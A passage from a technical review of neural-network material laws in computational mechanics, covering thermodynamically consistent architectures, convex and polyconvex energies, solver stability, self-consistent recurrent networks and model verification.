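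The standard network had the same number of trainable parameters as TANN, 72 in one dimension and about 3,000 in three. It also received the internal variable as an input and used a sub-network to predict how that variable changed, but then predicted the stress increment directly. In the tests, each network worked from its own earlier predictions, as it would in a solver, so errors could build up.

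The test paths were cyclic and random. The one-dimensional training data used strain increments of up to 0.014, while the tests used increments from 0.00001 to 1. The largest cycles reached a strain of 2, which would stretch the bar to three times its length. Steel cannot stretch that far, and the small-strain theory behind the data does not apply at such strains, but these cycles are a severe test of extrapolation. TANN became less accurate outside its training range, especially in the dissipation. Its stresses stayed close to the reference law, its dissipation stayed positive, and it predicted the tangent stiffness well even where the stress error was noticeable.

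The standard network was accurate only for increments close in size to those in its training data. A von Mises material responds elastically when stretched equally in all directions, but the network failed to predict this, and its error grew from cycle to cycle. Masi and colleagues calculated the free energy and dissipation from the network's predictions and found that they violated both laws of thermodynamics, although every training sample obeyed them. More data or more units might have reduced these errors but would not have guaranteed that the predictions obeyed the laws.

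It is harder to say how much of the difference comes from the thermodynamic structure, because TANN received the free energy and dissipation of every training sample and the standard network did not. The data were also free of noise and came from a law with a quadratic energy, which suits TANN's quadratic units. A standard network has no free energy of its own, so to check its predictions against the two laws, the researchers had to calculate one with the reference material's formulas. This shows only that the predictions do not fit that material's energy balance. Some other free energy might fit them better, though nothing in a standard network ensures that such an energy exists.

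### Securing the second law

The abstract of the 2020 paper describes both laws as built into the architecture, but TANN learns the sign of the dissipation only from its data. This matters most where the dissipation should be zero. If the bar is under a tension of 100 MPa, well inside its elastic range, its plastic strain should not change. If the sub-network instead predicts a change of −0.000001, the dissipation is −100 J per cubic metre, which violates the second law. The energy balance still holds because the bar's elastic energy rises by 100 J per cubic metre at constant strain.

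One remedy is to add a penalty to the training error whenever the predicted dissipation is negative. On the view that thermodynamics should be built into the network, this is a weak safeguard, because the penalty acts only on states that occur in training, and even there a small violation can remain if it improves the fit to the stresses.

A convex dissipation potential gives a guarantee. Rosenkranz, Kalina and colleagues (2024), in *Viscoelasticty with physics-augmented neural networks*, use one for viscoelastic materials, whose stress depends on the speed of loading. Besides the free energy ψ, their model has a network for a potential φ that depends on the rate of the internal variable, ζ̇. The two together determine how the internal variable evolves:

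−∂ψ/∂ζ = ∂φ/∂ζ̇.

The left side is the force that drives the internal variable, and the right side is the material's resistance to its change. The dissipation is force times rate, so D = (∂φ/∂ζ̇) ζ̇. Now let φ be convex, zero at zero rate and never negative. A convex curve lies on or above each of its tangents. If we draw the tangent at the current rate and follow it back to zero rate, this means

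φ(0) ≥ φ(ζ̇) − (∂φ/∂ζ̇) ζ̇,

and therefore D ≥ φ(ζ̇) − φ(0) ≥ 0. For the steel bar, φ is a V-shaped curve, 200 MPa times the absolute value of the plastic strain rate. Its slope always has the same sign as the rate, so their product is never negative.

An input convex neural network is convex by construction. Each layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, with non-negative weights, then applies a convex, non-decreasing activation function. The original input may also enter each layer directly, with weights of either sign. The output is convex because a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is a non-decreasing convex function of a convex function.

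The remaining conditions can be met by subtracting the tangent line at zero, N(0) + N′(0)x, from the network's output N(x). This leaves the curvature unchanged and puts the minimum, with value zero, at x = 0. For example, a single softplus unit, ln(1 + eˣ), becomes ln cosh(x/2). These properties hold for any permitted weights, so even an untrained network of this kind satisfies the second law.

Many later designs let the potential depend on the driving force instead, so that its derivative gives the rate directly. *A physics-augmented neural network framework for modeling and detecting thermo-visco-plastic behavior* (2025) applies a rectifying function to such a potential, which makes it flat for small forces. The internal variable therefore does not change until the force reaches a threshold, which reproduces a yield stress. *Inelastic Constitutive Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) has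 the same feature. It uses a type of network that is meant to be easier to interpret, with trainable functions on its connections instead of single weights.

A convex dissipation potential is sufficient to satisfy the second law but not necessary, although the paper on Kolmogorov-Arnold networks states that the potential must be convex. *A Complement to Neural Networks for Anisotropic Inelasticity at Finite Strains* passes the output of a convex network through a second network whose output never decreases as its input increases. The combined potential need not be convex, but wherever its gradient is nonzero, it points in the same direction as the convex potential's gradient, which is enough to keep the dissipation non-negative.

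With two suitable potentials, one framework can describe many kinds of material behaviour. In *Convex neural networks learn generalized standard material models*, Flaschel, Steinmann and colleagues (2025) tested their framework on synthetic data from five hand-made laws. It handled elastic, viscoelastic, plastic and viscoplastic responses, including hardening. *A Convex Route to Thermoelasticity* (2026) extends the approach to elastic materials with changing temperature, using convex networks for the internal energy and the dissipation potential.

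Some designs impose constraints that thermodynamics does not require. Rosenkranz and colleagues also make the free energy jointly convex in the strain and the internal variables. This makes the tangent stiffness positive, which helps the solver and simplifies training, but it excludes softening. The softening bar modelled by Masi and colleagues has the free energy ½E(ε − ζ)² + ½Hζ², where ε is the strain, ζ is the plastic strain and H = −10 GPa. If ε and ζ grow by equal amounts, the first term stays constant and the second curves downwards, so this energy is not convex. Masi and colleagues could model the bar because they did not require their energy to be convex.

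### Constitutive artificial neural networks

A purely elastic material dissipates no energy, so the free energy alone defines its material law. Kevin Linka and Ellen Kuhl used this in their 2022 paper *A new family of Constitutive Artificial Neural Networks towards automated model discovery*. They aimed to build a network whose trained weights an engineer can read as material constants.

The inputs are invariants, combinations of the deformation that do not change when the observer or an isotropic specimen turns. For an incompressible rubber two are enough. In terms of the stretches λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, the ratios of new to old length along three perpendicular directions, they are

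I₁ = λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² and I₂ = λ₁²λ₂² + λ₂²λ₃² + λ₃²λ₁².

The invariants I₁ and I₂ both equal 3 in the undeformed state. A rubber strip pulled to twice its length has stretches of 2, 0.707 and 0.707, so I₁ is 5 and I₂ is 4.25. The network takes the differences I₁ − 3 and I₂ − 3, raises each to the first and second power, and uses each result both unchanged and in an exponential function, which gives eight terms. The free energy is their weighted sum, with 12 independent weights, and the program differentiates it to get the stress.

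Each term corresponds to a piece of a known hand-made law. If training leaves only the term linear in I₁ − 3, the network reduces to the neo-Hookean law of rubber elasticity, with a shear modulus of twice the coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.2 MPa, the strip stretched to double its length stores 400 kJ per cubic metre and carries a stress of 0.7 MPa, based on its original area. Other combinations give the Mooney-Rivlin, Yeoh and Demiray laws. Training on classic rubber tests in tension, biaxial extension and pure shear both selected the terms and fitted their constants.

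Such a network resembles a hand-made law whose terms are selected automatically. This makes it easy to inspect and limits overfitting when data are scarce, but it can only combine the terms its designers supplied. More recent work reduces the need for stress data. *CANN-EUCLID* (2026) identifies constitutive networks from measurements over the whole specimen, known as full-field data.

### Polyconvex networks

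At large strains, a stored energy can be thermodynamically consistent and still leave the equilibrium problem without a solution. Requiring the energy to be convex in the deformation gradient F is too strong a remedy. For an undeformed block, F is diagonal with entries (1, 1, 1), and for the same block rotated by half a turn, the entries are (−1, −1, 1). Both states are free of stress and store no energy. The midpoint of the two matrices has entries (0, 0, 1), which describes a block crushed to a line. The value of a convex function at the midpoint cannot exceed the average of its values at the ends, so crushing the block would take no energy.

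J. M. Ball's 1976 theory of polyconvexity avoids this. An energy is polyconvex if one can write it as

ψ(F) = g(F, cof F, det F),

where g is convex in all 19 of its arguments together. The nine entries of F describe how lines deform, the nine entries of its cofactor matrix, cof F, describe how areas deform, and the determinant det F is the ratio of new to old volume. The unturned and the turned block both have a determinant of 1, so the midpoint of their arguments also has a determinant of 1. The crushed block has a determinant of 0. It is therefore not the midpoint of these arguments, and its energy can be infinite, as it should be. If the energy also grows fast enough at extreme deformations, Ball's theory guarantees that a deformation with the least energy exists.

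Convex layers can meet this condition exactly. For an isotropic material, the usual inputs are I₁, the sum of the squared entries of F; I₂, the sum of the squared entries of cof F; and the determinant J. Since I₁ and I₂ are convex functions of the arguments of g, the network must be convex in its inputs and must never decrease as I₁ or I₂ grows. Forbidding negative weights on these two inputs and between layers is enough. J is already an argument of g, so its weights may have either sign. Negative weights on J are needed because compressing a material lowers J and must raise the energy.

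Linka and Kuhl use a more restrictive design. They keep the invariants in separate branches and add the results at the end, because a product of convex functions is generally not convex. Adding the branches preserves convexity but leaves out all interaction between the invariants, some of which a convex network can represent.

The choice of inputs also requires care. For their convex small-strain energy, Rosenkranz and colleagues had to drop one of the three standard invariants, the trace of the cubed strain, because it is not convex. In one dimension it is x³, which curves downwards for negative x. They replaced it with the trace of the fourth power, which is convex and, with the other two invariants, carries the same information.

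The energy can be convex in the strain without being convex in the network's other inputs. *Physics Augmented Machine Learning Discovery of Composition-Dependent Constitutive Laws* (2025) models 3D-printed materials with a partially convex network. The strain invariants pass through convex layers, while the properties that identify the material pass through ordinary layers, so the energy can depend on those properties in any way. *Mixture of Polyconvex Neural Potentials for Parametric Hyperelasticity* (2026) replaces the single network with a combination of several polyconvex energies. On printed materials absent from the training data, the combination predicted the stress reliably across repeated training runs and was less sensitive than the single network to the number of units and the sharpness of their activation functions.

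Some energies are not polyconvex, and fitting them with a polyconvex network would misrepresent the material model. For such cases, *Neural Network Enhanced Polyconvexification of Isotropic Energy Densities in Computational Mechanics* (2025) presents a network trained to approximate the polyconvex envelope, the largest polyconvex function that nowhere exceeds the original energy. The solver then uses this approximation, which is well behaved and has a mathematically defined link to the original energy.

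### Soils and foundations

Soils are hard to model because nobody knows in advance which internal variables describe them. *Thermodynamically Consistent Machine-Learned Internal State Variable Approach for Data-Driven Modeling* (He and Chen, 2022) uses one recurrent network to infer the variables from the history of stress and strain, and a second network to compute a free energy from them. A penalty discourages negative dissipation. He and Chen applied the model to laboratory tests in which soil is sheared back and forth while the water in its pores cannot escape. The tests differ in the cyclic stress ratio, which is the largest shear stress divided by the initial vertical stress.

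After training on the tests with ratios of 0.15 and 0.17, the network had a relative stress error of about 3.2% on those tests and 9.4% on the remaining test, which had a ratio of 0.16. The predicted dissipation was non-negative in all three. The test data are real measurements, which few papers in this field use. But the only evidence for generalisation is one test whose ratio lies between those of the two training tests, and even there the error is about three times as large.

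Many of these models take the previous stress and internal variables as known inputs. Zhang, Karapiperis and Weeger (2025), in *t-PiNet*, object that these values are unknown when the model is used, so the practice overestimates accuracy and does not suit experimental data. Masi and colleagues avoided the accuracy problem in their tests, where the networks worked from their own predictions, but their training did need known internal variables. Zhang and colleagues identify these variables with a recurrent network. They checked the method on synthetic data, including data from the modified Cam-clay model, a standard hand-made law for clay, and then applied it to experiments on kaolin clay. They report that networks with thermodynamics built in did better than purely data-driven ones on loading beyond the training data.

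The same equations work for a whole foundation, with force and displacement in place of stress and strain. In *A POD-TANN approach for the multiscale modeling of materials*, Piunno, Stefanou and Jommi model a monopile (a single large tube that supports an offshore wind turbine) in clay. They ran a detailed finite element model under random horizontal forces of up to 1 MN and recorded the elastic and plastic strains and the hardening at every integration point. They then used proper orthogonal decomposition, a standard data-compression method, to reduce these records to the amplitudes of 100 spatial patterns, which serve as the internal variables. The network outputs an energy whose derivative with respect to the horizontal force gives the displacement of the pile head.

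On two load cycles outside the training set, the relative error was about 0.0001. The spatial patterns also let the engineer reconstruct the strains in the pile, which simplified foundation models usually cannot provide. However, the error was measured against the detailed simulation, which assumed a von Mises law for the clay. Piunno and colleagues also point out that changing the geometry, soil or boundary conditions means repeating the simulations and training a new network. For a wind farm on varied ground, this could use up much of the time saved.

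Thermodynamic networks fit into commercial software in the same way as other learned laws. *Geomechanical reservoir modelling with Thermodynamics-based Artificial Neural Networks (TANNs)* (Rabie, Arnold and colleagues, 2023) puts a TANN into an Abaqus user subroutine to model underground reservoirs for energy storage. The subroutine reads the trained weights from the input file as if they were material constants. The benchmark is a simulation with the same hand-made law that generated the training data, so it provides verification but not validation.

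### Energy data and internal variables

The original TANN needs the free energy and dissipation for every training sample. Simulations of the microstructure can supply both, but laboratory experiments seldom can. Later designs can be trained without these values.

| Design | Energy balance | Non-negative dissipation | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masi and colleagues | By structure | Learned from data | Stress, strain, internal variables, free energy, dissipation |
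| He and Chen, soil tests | By structure | Penalty in training | Stress and strain |
| Piunno and colleagues, monopile | By structure | Penalty in training | Force, displacement, simulated internal variables |
| Rosenkranz and colleagues | By structure | By structure | Stress and strain |

The drawback of training without energy data is that stresses alone do not determine how the work divides into stored and lost energy. Piunno and colleagues show that adding any function of the internal variables to the free energy leaves the stress unchanged and alters only the dissipation. Flaschel and colleagues found that different pairs of potentials can describe the same material.

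In the hardening version of the steel bar, with H = 10 GPa, the term ½Hζ² amounts to 20 kJ per cubic metre at a plastic strain of 0.002. The metal stores this energy and does not release it on unloading. A rival model could drop the term and count the 20 kJ as heat. If the plastic strain evolves in the same way, both models predict identical stresses, and both obey the second law up to a plastic strain of 0.02. Beyond that strain, the bar yields in reverse while still in tension, and the rival model's dissipation becomes negative. A network trained on smaller strains with only a penalty could learn either model. A convex dissipation potential excludes the rival model beyond 0.02, but below that value it does not determine which model gives the right amount of heat.

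The internal variables are still harder to choose. In He and Chen's soil tests, one variable left large errors, two were about enough, and using up to ten did not make the results worse. Flaschel and colleagues describe the number as a balance between accuracy and simplicity. *A Neural-Network Framework to Learn History-Dependent Constitutive Laws* treats the identifiability of internal variables as a separate problem. Thermodynamic structure does not reveal when there are too few. A network for the steel bar with no internal variables would conserve energy and never show negative dissipation, but it would predict that the bar returns to its original length after every load.

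## The case for meeting the solver's requirements first

A material law can obey the first and second laws of thermodynamics and still be useless in a finite element program, because the program may never reach equilibrium with it. Some researchers therefore put the solver's requirements first. The tangent stiffness must lead the iterations towards equilibrium, and the stress must not depend on how many steps the program takes along a loading path. Trial displacements that the program later rejects must not change the law's stored loading history. On this view, a small energy error that may slightly distort the result is less serious than a breakdown that prevents the analysis from producing one.

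Kailai Xu, Daniel Huang and Eric Darve took this position in 2020 in *Learning Constitutive Relations using Symmetric Positive Definite Neural Networks*. They noted that earlier researchers had added physical constraints to their networks and reported better accuracy on validation data, but had not studied how simulations using those networks performed.

### How negative stiffness misleads the solver

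For example, the predicted stiffness of the rippled steel bar falls to −9 GPa in places, which for this bar means −9 kN per millimetre. Suppose an iteration ends at such a place and the applied load still exceeds the bar's resistance by 1 kN. The Newton-Raphson correction would stretch the bar by a further 0.005 mm if it used the true stiffness of 200 kN per millimetre, but with the predicted stiffness it shortens the bar by 0.11 mm. The next iteration starts almost four ripples away, where the stiffness may be quite different, and the iterations may never converge.

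Negative stiffness also causes problems in explicit solvers. An ordinary elastic body vibrates about its equilibrium position after a small disturbance. If its stiffness is negative, the internal force pushes it further from that position, and the disturbance grows.

### A tangent that cannot be negative

For a tangent stiffness matrix H, the solver-friendly condition is that Δε · HΔε is never negative, whatever the strain increment Δε. The network of Xu and colleagues meets it through its triangular output L. Since H = LLᵀ,

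Δε · LLᵀΔε = |LᵀΔε|² ≥ 0

for any weights at all. For the elastic sheet, with stiffnesses in GPa, the matrix L with rows (10, 0) and (3, 9.54) gives direct stiffnesses of 100 and cross-stiffnesses of 30. If the network outputs 3.2 instead of 3, both cross-stiffnesses rise to 32 together, so H is always symmetric. The condition allows zero stiffness, which a metal needs when it yields at constant stress.

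For metals, the researchers combine this network with a constant elastic stiffness. A smooth switching function selects the elastic stiffness while the previous stress is well below an estimated yield stress, and selects the network when the previous stress is above that estimate. The estimate can be rough as long as it is below the true yield stress, because the network can also represent elastic behaviour. They use 100 MPa for a material that yields at 300 MPa.

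They also tried requiring the tangent stiffness during yielding to be no greater than the elastic stiffness. This restriction is based on Drucker's postulate, a stability condition for plastic materials that they relate to the second law of thermodynamics. It made training harder without improving the predictions, so they dropped it. Someone who puts the solver first would treat any physical constraint the same way, keeping it only if it improves the simulation.

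### The truss experiment

The main evidence for the constrained tangent comes from a simulation of a steel truss, 1 m long and divided into four elements. One end is fixed, and a force on the other end rises and falls over 0.2 seconds. Xu and colleagues used a hand-made material law to generate data for five load cases, with peak forces of 2.0, 2.4, 2.8, 3.2 and 3.6 MN. They held out the middle case and trained the network on the other four.

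The researchers compared three designs, in which the network outputs the stress, the stress increment or the factor L. Each design had versions with one to four hidden layers of 20 units. They trained every version from ten random starting points and kept the run with the lowest training error.

In the first test, each network received the correct strain and stress at one step and predicted the stress at the next. All three designs fitted the held-out data well. In the second test, the researchers put the networks into the finite element solver and ran the held-out load case. Most versions of the two unconstrained designs became unstable, while the displacements and stresses from the constrained design overlapped the reference solution. A good fit to stress data therefore did not show whether the simulation would run, even for a load in the middle of the training range.

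The researchers attribute the difference to accumulated error, which moves a network's inputs away from its training data. They consider networks without the constraint vulnerable to even slight drift. This is plausible, but the constrained design had other advantages. It was given the correct Young's modulus and the switching function for the elastic range, while the other two had to learn elastic behaviour from the data. An additional test with the same elastic stiffness and switching function in all three designs would have isolated the effect of the constraint. All the simulations also used a time-stepping method that damps rapid vibrations, which the researchers call crucial for robustness when the material law is only approximate.

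The constraint did not always prevent failure either. When the researchers varied the activation function, depth and width of the constrained network, 14 of the 80 combinations they list made the simulation fail. The most accurate network had three hidden layers of 20 units with tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function, but the same network with 40 units per layer failed. Most failures occurred in deep, wide networks trained on only 800 samples. One possible reason is that LLᵀ sets a lower limit on the stiffness but no upper limit, and does not stop it from changing sharply between neighbouring strains.

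Xu and colleagues then simulated thin plates of rubber-like material, titanium and fibre-reinforced titanium. For the reinforced plate, simulating all 800 fibres in detail took about 24 hours, while using the learned law took a few minutes. The stresses agreed reasonably well on average, though the learned law left out the peaks around individual fibres. The researchers trained this law without stress data. They inserted the known displacements and loads into the equations of motion and adjusted the network until the forces balanced, so the training error measured the same imbalance that a solver tries to remove. The plate tests included no unconstrained network for comparison.

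### Stable laws that create energy or hide softening

A symmetric, non-negative tangent does not guarantee energy conservation when the program obtains the stress by adding up increments, as it does in the design with the factor L, because the sum can depend on the strain path. Symmetry is enough to guarantee energy conservation if stress is a function of strain.

Suppose the stiffness of the sheet in direction 1 is 100 GPa when ε₂ is zero and rises steadily to 102 GPa when ε₂ is 0.001. The stiffness in direction 2 remains 100 GPa and both cross-stiffnesses remain 30 GPa, so the matrix is symmetric and positive throughout. An engineer stretches the sheet by 0.001 in direction 2, then by 0.001 in direction 1, and releases the two stretches in the same order. The stress σ₁ goes from 0 to 30, 132, 102 and then 2 MPa. The sheet has returned to its original shape but is now under stress, and it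 has released a net 1 kJ per cubic metre. Each further cycle adds another 2 MPa of stress and releases another 1 kJ per cubic metre.

A solver would run this simulation without difficulty. Xu and colleagues write that their design only "weakly" imposes convexity on the energy. Differentiating a single energy function, as thermodynamic architectures do, would rule out the error.

The constraint also excludes softening, which Xu and colleagues leave out of scope. If a concrete tie cracks at a stress of 3 MPa and the stress then falls to 1 MPa as the tie stretches, their network can at best hold the stress at 3 MPa. The simulation is then easier to run, but it overestimates the strength that remains after cracking, which is unsafe.

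### Why the number of steps matters

A recurrent network must also work with step sizes that were not in its training data. In 2022, Colin Bonatti and Dirk Mohr set out two requirements that have guided much of the later work on this problem. The first, stationarity, means that the stress and the memory stay constant while the strain stays constant. The second, self-consistency, means that predictions converge as the same strain path is divided into finer steps. The hand-made law for the steel bar meets both requirements.

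Wu and Noels (2024), in *Self-consistency Reinforced minimal Gated Recurrent Unit*, explain why training data rarely cover the step sizes that solvers need. Researchers use moderate or large strain increments to reach large strains without very long sequences. A network trained this way can give completely wrong predictions for tiny increments, such as those below 0.00001. Explicit solvers routinely take steps this small, and implicit solvers seldom do but may need to when a material is failing. He and Semnani (2023), in *Incremental Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Modeling of Path-dependent Material Behavior*, warn that inconsistent recurrent networks can cause oscillations in a finite element analysis and prevent it from converging.

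The cause lies in how an ordinary recurrent network updates its memory. In its simplest form, the update is

hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b),

where xₜ is the current input, hₜ is the hidden state, and training sets W, U and b. The network performs one complete update per step, whether the step covers a large strain or none.

Consider a single memory value that keeps 90% of its old content at each step and takes the other 10% from the current strain:

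hₜ = 0.9 hₜ₋₁ + 0.1 εₜ.

After ten steps, only 35% of the old content remains. On a path with a total strain of 0.8, ten steps cover a strain of 0.02 if the path is divided into 400 steps, but only 0.00004 if it is divided into 200,000. The memory h therefore fades with the number of steps, when it should depend on the deformation. It also changes while the strain stays constant, because every call moves it closer to the current strain.

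### Scaling the update by the strain

The usual remedy is to make the change in memory depend on the size of the strain increment. Yatkın, Kõrgesaar and Kurban (2026), in *Embedding Consistent Recurrent Neural Networks in Finite Element Simulations*, use a particularly simple version called the Consistent RNN, or ConsRNN. At each step, the program splits the strain increment into its size, ‖Δεₜ‖, and its direction, nₜ. The direction and the old memory S determine a candidate state A, and the memory moves towards it by a fraction equal to the size:

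Aₜ = tanh(nₜWₓ + Sₜ₋₁Wₛ + b)

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + ‖Δεₜ‖ (Aₜ − Sₜ₋₁).

If the strain does not change, ‖Δεₜ‖ is zero and the memory stays the same. To see the effect of the number of steps, suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0, the candidate stays at 1, and the path again has a total strain of 0.8.

| Number of steps | Size of each step | Final memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8000 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5904 |
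| 400 | 0.002 | 0.5510 |
| 200,000 | 0.000004 | 0.5507 |

The values converge to 1 − e⁻⁰·⁸, or about 0.5507. In a trained network, the candidate changes along the path, but the same principle applies. The update is Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation in small steps, with distance travelled in strain space replacing time, so finer steps bring the result closer to the exact solution. That solution may still describe the material badly, because self-consistency concerns only the effect of step size.

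### Predicting failure in sheet steel

Yatkın and colleagues use ConsRNN to predict when sheet steel will fail. A hand-written plasticity law gives the stress, and the network calculates a damage value from the history of in-plane plastic strain. When the value reaches 1, the program deletes the element.

The data came from 19,098 detailed simulations, each following a path of two straight segments in strain space with 400 increments. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary recurrent network, which they call SimpleRNN, with the same number of hidden units. They chose it over LSTM and GRU networks, which use gates to control what they keep in memory, partly because those networks had failed the consistency requirement in *Self-consistent recurrent neural network for path dependent deformation* (2026).

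When the researchers divided one test path into 400, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 increments, the failure point that SimpleRNN predicted drifted away from the reference, while ConsRNN stayed close to it. The two networks also differ in their inputs, which are the total strains and the loading direction for SimpleRNN and the strain increments for ConsRNN. The researchers acknowledge that they compared two complete designs and did not isolate the effect of the update rule.

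They then wrote ConsRNN into an Abaqus VUMAT routine and deformed a single element along two prescribed paths, using between 400 and 200,000 increments. Across that range, the predicted failure point moved from 66.0% to 65.0% of the way along the first path, and from 98.3% to 96.9% along the second. The researchers never ran SimpleRNN inside Abaqus because they had already ruled it out after the tests in Python. The evidence against SimpleRNN is therefore strong for prescribed paths but indirect for structures.

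Consistency made ConsRNN less accurate at the training resolution of 400 increments. On paths with two to five segments, its mean squared error was 0.01223, about seven times SimpleRNN's 0.00172. Yatkın and colleagues argue that SimpleRNN's advantage would disappear at the varying step sizes of a real simulation. Its drift on two-segment paths makes this a reasonable inference, but they report no errors for the longer paths at other resolutions. They also gave priority to performance at varying step sizes when choosing ConsRNN's training settings. The version with the lowest validation error was less accurate away from 400 increments, so they used another.

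For a structural test, the researchers simulated a rigid indenter pressing into the centre of a steel plate clamped along its edges. One run deleted elements according to ConsRNN and the other according to an established hand-made fracture criterion. Both reached a peak force of 666.8 kN at a displacement of 177.0 mm. This agreement doesn't test the network, because both runs used the same plasticity law and deleted no elements before the peak. After the peak the runs diverged, and the final force was 189.4 kN with ConsRNN, 18% lower than the 231.8 kN with the hand-made criterion. It is not possible to tell which run is more accurate without a measurement of a real plate.

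Results from individual elements of the plate show the difference between consistency and accuracy more clearly. At one integration point, ConsRNN gave a final damage of 0.334 to 0.337 whether the history had 1,000 or 23,000 increments, while the hand-made criterion gave 0.698. The researchers caution that the two damage measures grow on different scales, so the gap is not a direct measure of error. Even so, agreement between results for different numbers of increments cannot show that 0.33 is the right amount of damage.

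The predicted damage also sometimes decreased, although real damage does not heal. The update formula permits this because S falls whenever the candidate A is below S. In a law where damage reduces the stiffness, such as σ = (1 − d)Eε, healing under load would mean negative dissipation. Here the damage value only determines when an element is deleted, so a decrease delays deletion without creating energy. Yatkın and colleagues warn that simply forbidding decreases could spoil the consistency of the update, and they leave a suitable formula to future work.

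Wu and Noels tested self-consistent networks more directly in a structural simulation. Their networks replaced the detailed simulation of a composite's microstructure while the solver loaded and unloaded a specimen with a hole. The two self-consistent designs remained accurate as the researchers varied the strain increments by three orders of magnitude. Randomly adding small increments to the training data also helped, but Wu and Noels consider it better to give the network the size of each increment as an input.

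### Steps larger than those in training

Some self-consistent networks tolerate finer steps much better than coarser ones. Bonatti and Mohr's Minimal State Cell, which they introduced in 2021, updates each memory value χ by

χₙₑw = gχₒₗd + (1 − g)β, with g = exp(−αν),

where ν is the size of the strain increment, β is the candidate value and α sets how quickly the memory moves towards it. If α and β are constant, two half-sized steps give exactly the same result as one full step, since exp(−αν/2) squared is exp(−αν). But the network calculates α and β again from the memory at every step, so the agreement is only approximate.

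In *Constitutive State-Space Modeling of Path-Dependent Plasticity*, Barreira, Soydan, Mohr and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of step size on four simulated materials (copper, two steels and a metal foam). A cell trained on paths of 500 increments had a mean squared error of 0.000006 on test paths with the same number. When the test paths had 125 increments, the error rose to 0.02, more than 3,000 times as much. Results were good when the steps were at least as fine as those in training. This suits explicit analysis, where the steps are usually tiny, but an implicit solver that takes large steps to save time could get large errors.

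The researchers propose a different design, the Constitutive State Space model. Its memory follows a linear differential equation, which the program solves exactly for a constant strain direction. Nonlinear layers then convert the memory into stress. The model's error stayed around 0.000001 across all combinations of training and test resolution, from 125 to 10,000 increments per path. Like the Minimal State Cell, the model keeps the stress exactly constant when the strain does not change.

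Barreira and colleagues made the finer test data by drawing straight lines between the 125 original stress values of each path, not by running new simulations. The tests therefore show whether a model reproduces those lines at different step sizes. They do not measure how well it predicts details between the original points, such as the exact strain at which the metal yields. The researchers also tested only single material points, deliberately leaving out equilibrium iterations and other effects of the solver.

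The new model also needs more storage. The best version for copper has 360 memory values per integration point, compared with seven state variables in the hand-made law that generated the data. A structure with 100,000 integration points therefore requires 36 million stored numbers instead of 700,000.

For materials whose response depends on loading speed, the update needs time as well as strain. Heidenreich, Meyer and Mohr (2025), in *Extended Minimal State Cells (EMSC)*, extend the Minimal State Cell to such materials and to changing temperatures, while retaining the two requirements. *Learning the Constitutive Behavior of Materials via Neural Operators and Causal Attention* avoids step-by-step memory. Its network maps the whole strain path to the whole stress path at once, which makes it less dependent on how finely the path is sampled. However, a finite element program finds the strain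 path one increment at a time. To use this network, it would have to store the growing path at every integration point and process it again for each new stress, whereas a recurrent network needs only its current memory.

### Memory during equilibrium iterations

An implicit solver may call the material law several times before it accepts an increment. If the law overwrites its memory at every call, a rejected trial can corrupt the result. Suppose the steel bar has just reached its yield stress at a strain of 0.001, and the solver first tries a strain of 0.004. The law calculates a plastic strain of 0.003 and a stress of 200 MPa. The solver rejects this strain as too large and tries 0.003. If the law has kept the plastic strain from the rejected trial, it calculates 200 GPa × (0.003 − 0.003), or zero stress, when the correct value is 200 MPa.

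Hand-made laws avoid this by starting every trial from the internal variables at the end of the last accepted increment. Abaqus supplies these variables to UMAT. A recurrent network can do the same if the routine stores its hidden state among them. A network that keeps its hidden state elsewhere and updates it at every call would repeat the error seen in the bar.

In *Non-linear Mechanical Field Reconstruction Coupling Recurrent Neural Networks* (2027), Guevara Garban, Chemisky and colleagues apply a similar rule to an ordinary LSTM network that predicts the average stress in a titanium plate with a hole. During training, they randomly resample the loading paths to between 25 and 1,001 steps so that the network does not associate the material's behaviour with one step size. They point out that this method is hard to extend beyond the step sizes used in training, so they also control when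 the network's memory may change.

Their program keeps a committed strain, a committed stress and a committed hidden state. For each new strain, it proceeds as follows.

1. If the strain equals the committed strain, the program returns the committed stress.
2. Otherwise, the network calculates a provisional stress and hidden state from the committed hidden state.
3. If the strain has moved by at least a set tolerance since the last commitment, the program commits the new values. If it has moved less, the program returns the provisional stress and leaves the memory unchanged.

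The tolerance is about 0.0003, a tenth of the typical strain increment in the data. Small steps in the same direction add up, because the program measures the distance from the last committed strain. A path with very fine steps therefore updates the memory about as often as one with steps of 0.0003.

As Guevara Garban and colleagues note, this rule accepts new internal variables when the strain has changed enough, whereas a standard finite element program accepts them when the equilibrium iterations converge. In the bar example, the rejected trial changed the strain by 0.003, ten times the tolerance, so the rule on its own would have stored the wrong state. An implicit solver would still have to determine which trials to accept.

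The rule can also leave a jump in the stress. At exactly the committed strain, the program returns the stored stress. At any other strain, however close, the LSTM runs a full update, and the result may differ from the stored stress by a finite amount. A tangent stiffness calculated across this jump would be meaningless. Training on fine steps should make the jump smaller, but only a change to the update itself can guarantee that it disappears. ConsRNN has no jump because the change in its memory shrinks to zero with the strain increment.

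## The case for judging each model by its intended use

The energy-producing law of the elastic sheet has a stress error of only about 1.5%, which an engineer might reasonably accept for a structure that carries one steady load. But after 33 square cycles, the law has released more energy than the true material stores at the far corner of the square. The law would be useless for the foundation of an offshore wind turbine, which wind and waves load millions of times.

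Engineers who judge models by their intended use require evidence suited to the decision a model supports and the harm a wrong answer would do. They hold that no architecture is trustworthy by itself. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) applies this view to learned models in 16 recommendations. Its examples of hybrid models, which contain a learned part inside a conventional simulation, include learned constitutive laws.

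They still advise modellers to let conservation laws guide the choice of structure, and they want validation to cover physical laws too if a model is meant to explain how a system works. On this view, a thermodynamic architecture is one piece of evidence, and its weight depends on the model's intended use.

### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that those equations represent reality well enough for the intended use. One part of verification is code verification, in which engineers run the program on a problem with a known exact solution. If halving the element size should theoretically cut the error to a quarter but only halves it, the code may contain a bug.

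Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a realistic problem whose exact answer is unknown. Suppose a retaining wall moves 10.4 mm in one analysis and 10.1 mm in another with elements half the size. If halving the element size cuts the error to a quarter, the 0.3 mm difference is three times the remaining error, so that error is 0.1 mm and the exact solution of the equations is close to 10.0 mm. This method is called Richardson extrapolation.

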